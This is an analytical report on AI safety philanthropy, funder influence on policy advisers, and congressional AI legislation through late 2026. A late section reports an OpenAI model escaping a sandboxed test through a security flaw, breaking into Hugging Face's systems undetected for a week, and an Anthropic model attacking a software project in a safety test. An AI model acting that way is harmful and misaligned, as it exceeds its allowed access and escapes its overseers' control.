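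By September 2026 the argument had become part of national politics. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), published in the Examiner, reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI. Six days later, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) described the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Critics called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern.

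"Allies" is a loose word for Anthropic's early backers. Moskovitz did invest in the company, and he funded many of the groups that warn about AI. But two months after Crozier's article, as Anthropic prepared to list its shares, he said publicly that the company should slow down. A donor who has profited from a company can still fund criticism of it.

### A new name and several different totals

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In its announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it was moving from one main philanthropic partner to several. It had directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 by the time of the announcement. Elsewhere, it said that for most of its history it had worked mainly as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures.

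Published totals differ partly because Coefficient Giving chooses grants and Good Ventures or another donor pays for them. Good Ventures has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that it would operate as a limited liability company, which, unlike a foundation, does not have to publish an annual tax return listing its grants. A reporter who searches the funder's announcements may therefore find different names and dates from one who searches a foundation's tax returns.

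Horizon's funding could be miscounted, because Politico attributed the 2022 money to Open Philanthropy and the Examiner attributed the 2023 money to Good Ventures. For example, if a funder announces a $10 million grant in 2023 and a foundation pays half that year and half the next, one reporter will count $10 million for 2023 and another will count $5 million. Adding the announcement to both payments would give $20 million.

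The overall totals vary even more:

| Figure | What it counts | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| More than $580 million | Open Philanthropy's support for AI safety, as of late 2025 | The Chronicle of Philanthropy |
| More than $4 billion | Money directed to all causes from 2014 to November 2025 | Coefficient Giving |
| More than $5 billion | Moskovitz and Tuna's giving through Good Ventures | Stanford PACS |
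| More than $8 billion | Money directed to all causes from 2014 to November 2026 | Associated Press |

The Associated Press figure comes from *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). If it counts the same thing as Coefficient Giving's own figure, the organisation directed about as much money in one year as in the previous eleven. Coefficient Giving did raise its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion in July 2026. But more likely, the larger total includes promises not yet paid or other money that the smaller one leaves out.

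Only about a seventh of the $4 billion went to AI safety, and much of that paid for technical research rather than advice to officials. The largest figure in circulation comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, which the conservative Bull Moose Project published in June 2026. It put Moskovitz at the centre of a network of donors and credited Coefficient Giving with $3.9 billion in grants, which is close to the organisation's own total for all causes, including malaria and animal welfare.

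The New York Post, a conservative tabloid, then used the report to argue that "doomers" had been spending a fortune. It said the network had already spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion, so most of the $43 billion had not yet been spent. The Post put donations to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations at $611 million, or about a tenth of the spending to date. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post that quotes the article, called it deceptive. The Bull Moose Project also reported that Moskovitz had made $135 million in political donations, all to Democrats. Those donations are separate from the research grants, but they help explain why Republicans distrust the grants.

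### Who owns the Anthropic shares now?

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it, their spokesman, Levine, told The New York Times in an article excerpted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Levine would not name the non-profit. The Examiner had reported in April 2026 that the stake was worth roughly $500 million and had gone to Moskovitz's "charity". By the time Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the Times put the stake's value in the billions.

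The same article said Moskovitz had served as a board observer at Anthropic, a role that allows someone to attend meetings but not vote. He told the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down.

The transfer answers the charge that Moskovitz might get richer from rules that favour Anthropic, but it doesn't remove every financial interest. If the non-profit still holds the shares and pays for AI policy work, its budget grows when Anthropic's value rises. Outsiders can't check either condition without knowing the non-profit's name. The evidence for the transfer comes mainly from the couple's own spokesman, though he would have little reason to invent something that the non-profit's future tax filings could contradict.

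### The money expected from AI companies

Anthropic's listing valued the company at a record $1.5 trillion and could create far more donors with a stake in AI. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to Pollard. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, into a public benefit fund. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so charities don't expect an immediate windfall.

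Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that leading AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving in the United States. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, gave a similar figure of about $40 billion, which depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Both estimates depend on AI companies keeping their value and donors keeping their promises, so their similarity does not make them reliable. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes.

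Most of the money will probably go to causes such as global health, but AI policy is a small field. Even 1 per cent of Ransohoff's estimate would give it $370 million a year, nearly four times what CSET received from Open Philanthropy in its two big grants.

Stan also pointed out that checks on AI companies may come to depend on those companies' share prices. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in two groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a non-profit that Coefficient Giving supports with a $36 million grant. If AI shares fall, donors will have less to spend on investigators like these, so a harsh finding that lowers share prices could reduce the investigators' own funding.

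Reporters may also find the new donors harder to trace than Moskovitz. Anthropic works with companies that run donor-advised funds, accounts from which people recommend gifts to charity. The Examiner reported that Horizon had already received millions of dollars from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which runs such funds. Public filings name the foundation that made the grant but don't have to name the person who recommended it.

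## Do funders shape what the advisers say?

Funders probably do shape what advisers say, but more by choosing whom to pay than by telling them what to conclude. Money could change the AI scenarios officials hear if a funder dictated an adviser's conclusions, if advisers adjusted their views to keep a funder's support, or if a funder paid for more people who already agree with it to work in Washington. Critics and defenders are often talking about different kinds of influence. When RAND insists that no funder can affect its analysis, it is denying that funders dictate its conclusions, but a critic who thinks Washington has too many catastrophe specialists is mostly objecting to whom funders choose to pay.

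### Dictation, trimming and selection

A funder who dictated an adviser's conclusions would leave traces in contracts, emails and edited drafts. An example unrelated to AI comes from Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy. Michèle Flournoy of CNAS wrote to the ambassador of the United Arab Emirates about a study of drone exports: "Please let us know whether this is what you had in mind." The ambassador praised the finished report. CNAS then published a version suggesting that US refusals to supply drones lead countries to turn to China. The exchange doesn't prove that the ambassador changed a conclusion, but it is the kind of evidence to look for. No similar exchange between Open Philanthropy and its AI grantees appears to be public.

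Trimming is harder to detect because nobody has to give an instruction. The best sign would be an adviser whose position shifted after a grant when nothing else had changed. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) describes a $1 million gift from Coca-Cola's foundation to an association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay. Around the time of the gift, it began to call the evidence "unclear".

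Advisers can also avoid some questions. Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas studied think tanks' research on nuclear weapons and concluded that the most generous funders affect which questions researchers take up, according to Responsible Statecraft. An AI researcher could likewise write accurate papers about biological weapons but never study unfair decisions about benefits.

Funders may choose advisers who already share their views. A researcher could test this by checking what an adviser wrote before being funded, or by comparing the applicants a programme accepted with those it rejected. A former congressional staffer interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said that companies can support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". Open Philanthropy's 2022 invitation to fellows who shared its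 interest in catastrophic risks suggests that funders concerned with AI safety do something similar.

Donors' choices about which experts to support can mislead a legislator even when everyone involved is honest. If ten experts give the same warning, the legislator may count them as ten independent opinions without knowing that one donor chose to support them all.

### Who would gain from licensing?

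The case for a financial motive depends largely on licensing. Some Open Philanthropy grantees recommended licences, and if those would protect leading companies, the advice could have enriched Open Philanthropy's main donor, an investor in Anthropic.

Berkeley researcher Deborah Raji thought licensing would entrench those companies, while Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy thought it would burden them most. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University agreed with Raji, telling Politico for *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would put today's leaders in the best position.

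The two sides are partly talking about different companies. If a licence cost $20 million in testing, security and legal work, it would add 2 per cent to the bill for a company spending $1 billion on a model and 20 per cent for a challenger spending $100 million, so Raji is right about the challenger. Levine is right about small firms whose models fall below the licensing threshold, because they would pay nothing. The leader could still lose if waiting for a licence gave its rivals time to catch up.

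Lobbying offers a rough test, because companies that expected licensing to protect them should have asked for it. Sam Altman of OpenAI did so in 2023. But a co-founder of Anthropic, which by then had closer ties to Open Philanthropy than OpenAI did, publicly opposed the idea.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, think tank experts and others. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees worried that companies would secure weak rules or none. Only three discussed using regulation to hold back competitors, and two of them doubted that it mattered. One said AI companies were not seeking such protection because they had yet to turn their products into a successful business. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run cost billions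 of dollars.

Interviewees also described companies trying to weaken the European Union's AI Act, including by raising the computing threshold for advanced models. A higher threshold covers fewer companies, so an established company that wanted to burden its challengers would normally prefer a lower one.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central government regulator for AI, partly because interest groups could capture it. But it accepts that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, although large ones have often used existing rules to their advantage.

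More recent spending is harder to interpret. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 midterms. The centre, which campaigns for tighter election finance laws, compares these gifts with the cryptocurrency industry's spending against strict oversight. But the total combines gifts from OpenAI and Anthropic with those from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm promised in 2023 to back opponents of "misguided regulatory policy", and it doesn't show how much of the money supported or opposed any particular rule.

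Companies may want a smaller advantage than licensing would give them. The former staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company might ask the government to turn the company's existing practices into law, so that it would avoid new costs while its competitors paid to catch up. That could help explain why the technology industry's trade body praised the June 2026 draft law, which combined audits of large AI developers with a three-year halt to new state rules.

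On balance, the lobbying fits Levine's account better than Raji's, since leading companies have not campaigned together for licences. But lobbying is evidence only of what companies expected. Congress never adopted licensing, so nobody has seen who would gain from it. Even if licensing benefited Anthropic, that would not prove a financial motive, because a donor who feared catastrophe would have funded much the same advice without owning any shares.

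### What research on sponsors has found

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine, where researchers can compare many trials of similar products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, drew on 75 papers about drug and device studies. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50 of 100 independent studies were favourable, about 67 of 100 sponsored ones would be. Standard checks for bias did not explain the gap.

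*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom 2024) found that a psychiatric drug appeared 49 per cent more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. To account for the possibility that manufacturers might sponsor better drugs, the paper compared trials that tested the same drugs against each other under different funders. The antidepressant Effexor, for example, did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's manufacturer paid for, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

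Most of the difference arose because sponsored trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well. The effect shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, which makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result. Oostrom found no evidence that sponsors had chosen patients, doses or trial lengths to favour their drugs.

Sponsorship can mislead a think tank's readers even when every paper it publishes is accurate. For example, a think tank could run five studies of a danger and publish only the two alarming ones. Think tanks generally don't have to register studies in advance, so outsiders can't count the unpublished ones.

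Some reviews find no sponsorship effect, but they can be too small to show whether one exists. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a 2013 review of 67 infant formula trials, found no significant link between funders and conclusions. Of the 40 industry trials, 32 (80 per cent) reached a positive conclusion, compared with seven of the 11 trials with other declared funding (64 per cent). The ratio of those two rates is about 1.26, close to Cochrane's figures, but with only 11 trials in one group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

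Having several funders may reduce their influence. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Differences in the kinds of trial could explain some of that gap, but it is still a reason to worry more about a think tank with one dominant donor, as CSET had, than about one with many donors.

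Comments on proposed federal rules, which anyone can submit, are closer to policy advice. Bertrand and colleagues matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with grants from large companies' foundations to non-profits. A non-profit was 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if that company's foundation had given it money in the previous year. The comparison allowed for the general tendency of some companies and non-profits to work on the same issues.

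A company and a non-profit used the most similar language in their comments in the year after the company gave the non-profit a grant, even compared with other comments by the same pair. When a non-profit that the company had recently funded also commented, the agency's explanation of its final rule was closer to the company's comment.

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Non-profits may sell their comments, which would be dictation or trimming. Or, just as a rule comes up, companies may give money to groups that already agree with them, which would be selection. The timing makes pure selection less likely, since a company would have to notice each time a group agreed with it and pay quickly. But even selection can mislead regulators who don't know about the grant. A Monsanto executive, writing about groups that would defend the company's weedkiller, said the key was "keeping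 Monsanto in the background".

These findings apply most directly to AI companies, which sell the product that officials may regulate. Open Philanthropy is mainly interested in the policy itself. The drug trials can't show whether a donor with strong beliefs puts more or less pressure on advisers than a company with a product.

### Can officials see who is paying?

Knowing who funds a think tank would help officials decide how far to discount its advice, but many American think tanks disclose little about their funding. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) reports that 35 per cent of the North American think tanks in its survey disclose their funding sources, compared with 67 per cent in Asia and 58 per cent in Africa. The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) reports that about 40 per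 cent of 75 leading American foreign policy think tanks disclosed no donors.

The Quincy Institute, which opposed the war with Iran, suggested that money from the defence industry and governments might explain why so many think tanks supported the war. But the funding and the support could be correlated because donors chose think tanks that already held hawkish views.

The tracker follows money from foreign governments, the American government and Pentagon contractors, so it would miss a grant from Open Philanthropy. A January 2025 proposal by the Quincy Institute would make non-profits that try to influence policy name their corporate and government donors above $10,000, but it doesn't mention foundations or wealthy individuals. Congress would have to cover those donors too if it wanted to treat safety-minded philanthropy and the AI industry alike.

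### Grantees who disagreed

Several cases count against the idea that Open Philanthropy controls its grantees. For example, RAND had taken Open Philanthropy's money for biosecurity, yet it publicised its own finding that the chatbots of 2023 did not measurably raise the risk of a biological attack. If sponsors usually distort evidence through selective publication, as in the drug trials, this is the kind of result that should have gone unpublished.

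In front of senators, Dewey Murdick of CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely, contradicted RAND's Jeff Alstott about the same threat. Some Horizon fellows have also published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

These cases are good evidence that funders don't dictate what advisers say. They are weaker evidence that advisers don't soften their views to please funders, because CSET's money came in two very large grants, so Murdick had less reason to worry about one remark than a researcher whose one-year grant was about to expire.

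Disagreements between advisers are very weak evidence against selection by funders. Murdick and Alstott disagreed about chatbots, but both came from the same intelligence research agency and both wanted companies to screen DNA orders. A funder can choose people who agree on which problems deserve attention but who still sincerely disagree about the answers. The fellows' essays do suggest that Horizon's selection is not strict. Levine's statement that many AI policy grantees don't share Open Philanthropy's concerns would be further evidence of loose selection, but it is only the funder's own account.

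### The same tests for industry's experts

The science association AAAS said the AI companies that helped pay for its Senate fellows had no say in choosing or placing them. Horizon gives much the same assurance, and outsiders cannot check AAAS's any more easily than Horizon's. There is no public evidence that funders dictated what fellows in either program said.

A company could benefit from funding a fellow even if it has no influence over what the fellow says. The former staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that extra technical expertise sometimes makes congressional offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. Open Philanthropy could also benefit from funding independent fellows if people who understand the technology tend to take catastrophic risks more seriously.

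The interviews suggest that industry often exerts influence by choosing which subjects get discussed. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, followed by direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academics in 10. Even so, most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

Those counts show what a small, non-random sample of experts believed. Wei was a fellow at RAND, and gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the research. A paper about the dangers of industry influence suits donors who want AI companies regulated, so it deserves the same suspicion as a company-funded paper about the dangers of regulation. In its favour, the paper warns against concluding that capture has already happened.

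*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) also covers only companies. The researchers searched news articles about major AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. The list shows which methods reporters have described, but not how often those methods work or whether philanthropists use them too.

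*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of industry with other advisers. It covers 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as business comments of the same length. One would expect the opposite if companies were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence.

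Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other groups did, but found no reliable difference. Thirty-eight organisations produced 55 per cent of self-citations: 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions. An official who wants independent evidence therefore has to check the author as well as the sector. The researchers did not assess the quality of the citations or measure their effect on regulators.

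### A study that could settle more of this

None of this research shows whether an outside-paid fellow changes what a congressional office does about AI, or whether a grant from Open Philanthropy or an AI company changes a think tank's conclusions. Researchers could study both, and it would be easier to start with the fellows.

Researchers would list every fellow's sponsor, host office and dates, then collect each host office's bills, public letters and hearing questions from before, during and after the placement. Coders who didn't know which offices had fellows would record the scenario in each document, such as an engineered virus, a race with China or an unfair hiring decision, and the remedy it proposed. This kind of coding is practical, since Leach (2026) has already analysed the themes of the Senate's 2023–2024 "Oversight of AI" hearings in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance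 of AI*.

Comparing offices before and after a fellow arrives would be misleading, because almost every office paid more attention to AI after ChatGPT's release. Fellows also choose offices that are already interested in AI. But Horizon says most of its fellows receive several offers, so when an office gets a fellow, other offices usually wanted the same person. The offices that were turned down would make a good comparison group if Horizon shared its records.

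Suppose catastrophe scenarios rose from 20 to 35 per cent of the AI documents in offices that got a fellow, and from 20 to 30 per cent in offices that lost one. The estimated effect would be 5 percentage points, the difference between the 15-point and 10-point increases. Researchers would also need to check that the percentages had been changing at similar rates in both groups before the fellows arrived or left.

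Researchers could compare sponsors to separate the influence of money from that of expertise. If fellows from Horizon, TechCongress and the AAAS group all shifted their offices in the same direction, technical knowledge would be the more likely cause. If only Horizon's fellows increased their offices' attention to catastrophe, researchers could compare those fellows' views with what they had written before they applied. Unchanged views would suggest that Horizon selected people who already held them. Views that changed after the fellowship began would be more consistent with fellows adjusting what they said to suit their funder.

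A study of this question would have a small sample, because few Horizon fellows have worked in congressional offices, and many TechCongress fellows worked on subjects other than AI or served before the current debate. It could detect a large effect but would probably miss a modest one.

Researchers could adapt the method of Bertrand and colleagues to think tanks. They could match the comments that Tran and colleagues collected with grants from companies and foundations, and test whether a grantee's arguments moved closer to its donor's after it received the money. Where Open Philanthropy had not commented on a rule, researchers could use its publications instead.

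Private memos would be the hardest material to get, because offices would have to volunteer them, probably in return for a promise to remove names. The researchers should register their analysis in advance and take no money from AI companies or the donors they study.

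## Have catastrophe scenarios pushed present harms off the agenda?

Catastrophe scenarios have probably not pushed present harms off Congress's agenda, at least judging by the laws it has passed. By early December 2026 Congress had not made AI companies test, license or hold back their most advanced models. Its main AI law for consumers deals with deepfakes, specifically realistic fake sexual images of real people. But Congress had also done little about the harms that critics expected it to neglect, and its laws can't show how members and aides might otherwise have spent their time.

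### The critics' case in 2023

Critics base their case on how seldom Congress legislates on technology. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University said that "we get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying attention". Deborah Raji of Berkeley feared in the same article that talk of extinction would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy.

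This argument works even if everyone involved is sincere and a catastrophe is possible. If Congress will pass only one big AI law in a decade and that law is about rogue machines, it won't help someone whose loan application is rejected by a biased program. AI companies might prefer that outcome, because rules on present harms would apply to products they already sell. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the journal *Nature* made a similar case and urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

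RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside AI's other effects. RAND can hire another researcher to cover both, but a Senate committee has limited time each year, so the time it spends on catastrophic risks leaves less for the other effects.

Some rules could also address both present harms and catastrophic risks. A law requiring companies to report serious incidents could cover a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to self-harm and an AI agent that broke into another company's network. But Congress would have to define an incident broadly and apply the law to more than the largest models.

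Experts do not divide neatly into two camps either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to choose, from 24 AI risks, the three that worried them most for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came top with 27 per cent, then centralisation of power with 24 per cent and disinformation with 22 per cent. Many of them presumably want Congress to deal with more than one kind of danger.

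The charge is also a causal claim, so it needs evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges one version, in which talk of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) increases hype and investment, and the hype then distracts from present harms. The paper points out that ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear.

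### Do warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms?

The best experimental evidence suggests that catastrophe scenarios do not push present harms off the agenda. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

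One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate harms and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

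Reading about existential risks from AI raised people's ratings of its capability to cause them by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, the rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points. In the third, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

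One exception came in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests some differences will appear by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not appear again in the larger third experiment.

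These findings are good evidence about the public, but they may not apply to Congress. A participant can give every danger a high rating, whereas a subcommittee that holds six hearings on AI and devotes one to extinction has only five for other topics. The participants also read a handful of headlines once, while a senator might hear the same scenario from a trusted aide for months.

Hoes herself claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, as she told the University of Zurich. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people think about chatbots, says the experiments do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

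### What did members hear and talk about?

Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* comes closest to testing whether catastrophe scenarios have pushed present harms aside in congressional hearings. She analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. One was about the future of journalism and another about deepfakes in elections. The other four dealt with principles for regulation, possible laws and the views of industry insiders.

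Leach agrees with the critics that present harms got too little attention, but she blames other ideas that, in her account, witnesses and senators kept returning to: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that it couldn't be stopped, and that America needed to stay ahead. Nvidia's chief scientist told senators the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he still said a pause in development would not happen.

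This is one researcher's reading of one subcommittee, and Leach is openly sceptical of what AI can do. She did not measure how many minutes each subject received. She says in one place that industry supplied ten of 16 participants and in another that 21 people testified, so industry's share is uncertain. Her evidence still counts against the idea that extinction was the main distraction.

Other congressional hearings varied in how much attention they gave to catastrophe. In June 2025, after Mark Beall testified on superintelligence, Representative Dusty Johnson suspected that the hearing had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", Transformer reported. Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Congress should worry more about catastrophe, counted almost no mentions of it at the Senate hearing he describes in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. At a March 2026 Senate Commerce subcommittee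 hearing called "Less Hype, More Help", the industry witnesses talked about health care, manufacturing and labour shortages, according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026).

Committees in both chambers also held hearings on how chatbots harm children, according to JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026*. A House roundtable that April covered members' worries about destruction, as well as questions about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots and about AI-made pornography of real people (*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026).

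*What Washington Says About AGI* is a blogger's rough survey of what members of Congress say in public. One AI model searched for every member's statements, and another scored them. The survey found roughly 20 members who took artificial general intelligence seriously, seven of whom were mainly worried about losing a race with China. It found no substantial statements on AI from 151 members. Model-scored results like these are noisy, and what members say in public may not match how they vote. A count of every AI hearing by subject would be better evidence, but nobody appears to have published one. Still, if most of Congress had been preoccupied with extinction, even a rough search should have found more statements about it.

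State legislatures are a useful comparison because they also have little time. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined reports by state committees on AI and found that 44 per cent discussed misinformation, while only 13 per cent mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm.

### What became law?

Congress has legislated on AI more often than its reputation suggests, mostly through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* found that Congress enacted 147 AI provisions between January 2020 and March 2025, 111 of them in defence authorisation acts. The observatory is a project of CSET, which has received most of its money from Open Philanthropy, but anyone can check the list against the statutes.

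Most of the provisions order studies, fund research or bring agencies together. Very few place requirements on AI systems, and none looks like the single big law the critics had in mind. Security was the most common risk they addressed, which the Emerging Technology Observatory links to the number of defence provisions. The provisions cover both possible catastrophes and present harms. One calls for a review of ways to protect against AI-enabled biological attacks, and others deal with forged images and AI's effects on children.

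Outside defence, the law firm Steptoe tracks selected AI bills. Its *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated to 3 August, lists one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The table compares that law with other measures on present harms and with the three main proposals for advanced AI, which Transformer reviewed in *The strongest AI bills yet* that December.

| Measure | Subject | What it does or would do | Furthest stage |
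|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Sexual deepfakes | Makes it a crime to publish exploitative sexual images without consent, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them | Law since May 2025 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Sexual deepfakes | Lets victims sue | Passed the Senate in January 2026 |
| KIDS Act | Children online | Includes a rule that chatbots must tell minors they are talking to AI | Passed the House in June 2026 |
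| GUARD Act | Children's chatbots | Requires chatbots to check users' ages | Reported by a Senate committee |
| AI Civil Rights Act | Bias | Protects people from discrimination by algorithms and lets them sue | Introduced |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Jobs, energy and safety | Stops new AI data centres until Congress passes laws on worker benefits, energy costs and government review of AI products | Introduced |
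| FRONTIER Act | Advanced AI | Creates a regulator, with reporting duties for developers | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced AI | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Advanced AI | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for some unintended actions by their models | Discussion draft |

Measures on sexual images and children have advanced furthest, while bills on bias and jobs have advanced no further than bills on catastrophe. Of the 27 measures Steptoe lists under civil liberties and consumer protection, only the TAKE IT DOWN Act had become law, and the DEFIANCE Act had passed one chamber. The other 25, including bills on copyright and election deepfakes, had not moved past introduction.

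Present harms seem to get onto the agenda more easily after a recent scandal with obvious victims. The Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act after people used xAI's Grok chatbot to mass-produce sexual images of adults and children, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The original text of the GUARD Act opens with findings that chatbots can show children sexual material and manipulate their emotions. Biased lending software also harms people, but they may never learn why a lender refused them.

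Privacy bills were not doing well even before the talk of extinction, which suggests that it did not displace them. Anna Lenhart, who worked on technology policy in Congress, recalls in *Welcome to Session 2 of the 118th US Congress* (2024) how much advocacy had already gone into trying to pass data protection and competition bills by January 2023, when ChatGPT was only weeks old.

More recent bills have stalled over ordinary disagreements. In December 2025 members of a House panel split over whether federal rules on children's online safety should override state laws, and over enforcement (Tech Policy Press, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The House passed the KIDS Act 267 to 117, but *Kids’ safety package wins House approval* (2026) described its prospects as dim because the two chambers favoured competing bills. In mid-November senators still hoped to attach online safety measures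 to the defence bill (Mollenkamp 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

Bills on AI safety have also met opposition. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two of them, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cited President Trump's opposition to regulation as one obstacle to agreement.

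Venkatasubramanian's premise that there would be only one chance has not held up well either, since Congress was still holding hearings and writing AI bills three years later. But he was right that time is scarce. The House began its pre-election recess a day early that September, while members of both parties were asking for AI legislation.

Most of President Biden's 2023 executive order, the largest federal action on AI of that period, was about subjects other than safety and security, including workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. A critic could still argue that 2023 was the best moment for a broad law on privacy and bias, and that senators spent part of it discussing licences for advanced AI. Nobody can know how that year would have gone without the advisers.

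### Is it still science fiction?

Venkatasubramanian called the focus on cataclysm "speculative science fiction" in 2023. That description is now partly out of date. In summer 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a test. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026), the model was supposed to have no internet access but reportedly exploited an unknown security flaw to get out. It then broke into Hugging Face's systems. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the intrusion for roughly a week. Lau and colleagues describe further disclosures that September, including breaches of government websites.

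These breaches and the Anthropic model's attack on a software project in the UK AI Security Institute's test show that the makers of an AI system can lose control of it for a time.

Human extinction is still a prediction, and none of these incidents came close to it. Venkatasubramanian also asked how likely the predicted disasters were, and no evaluation has reliably estimated the probability of the worst ones.

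### The case that the arguments are weak

Some philosophers think the main argument that AI could cause human extinction has a gap. The argument starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals would all seek it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), David Thorstad accepts that power is often useful but denies that this shows what an AI system would do.

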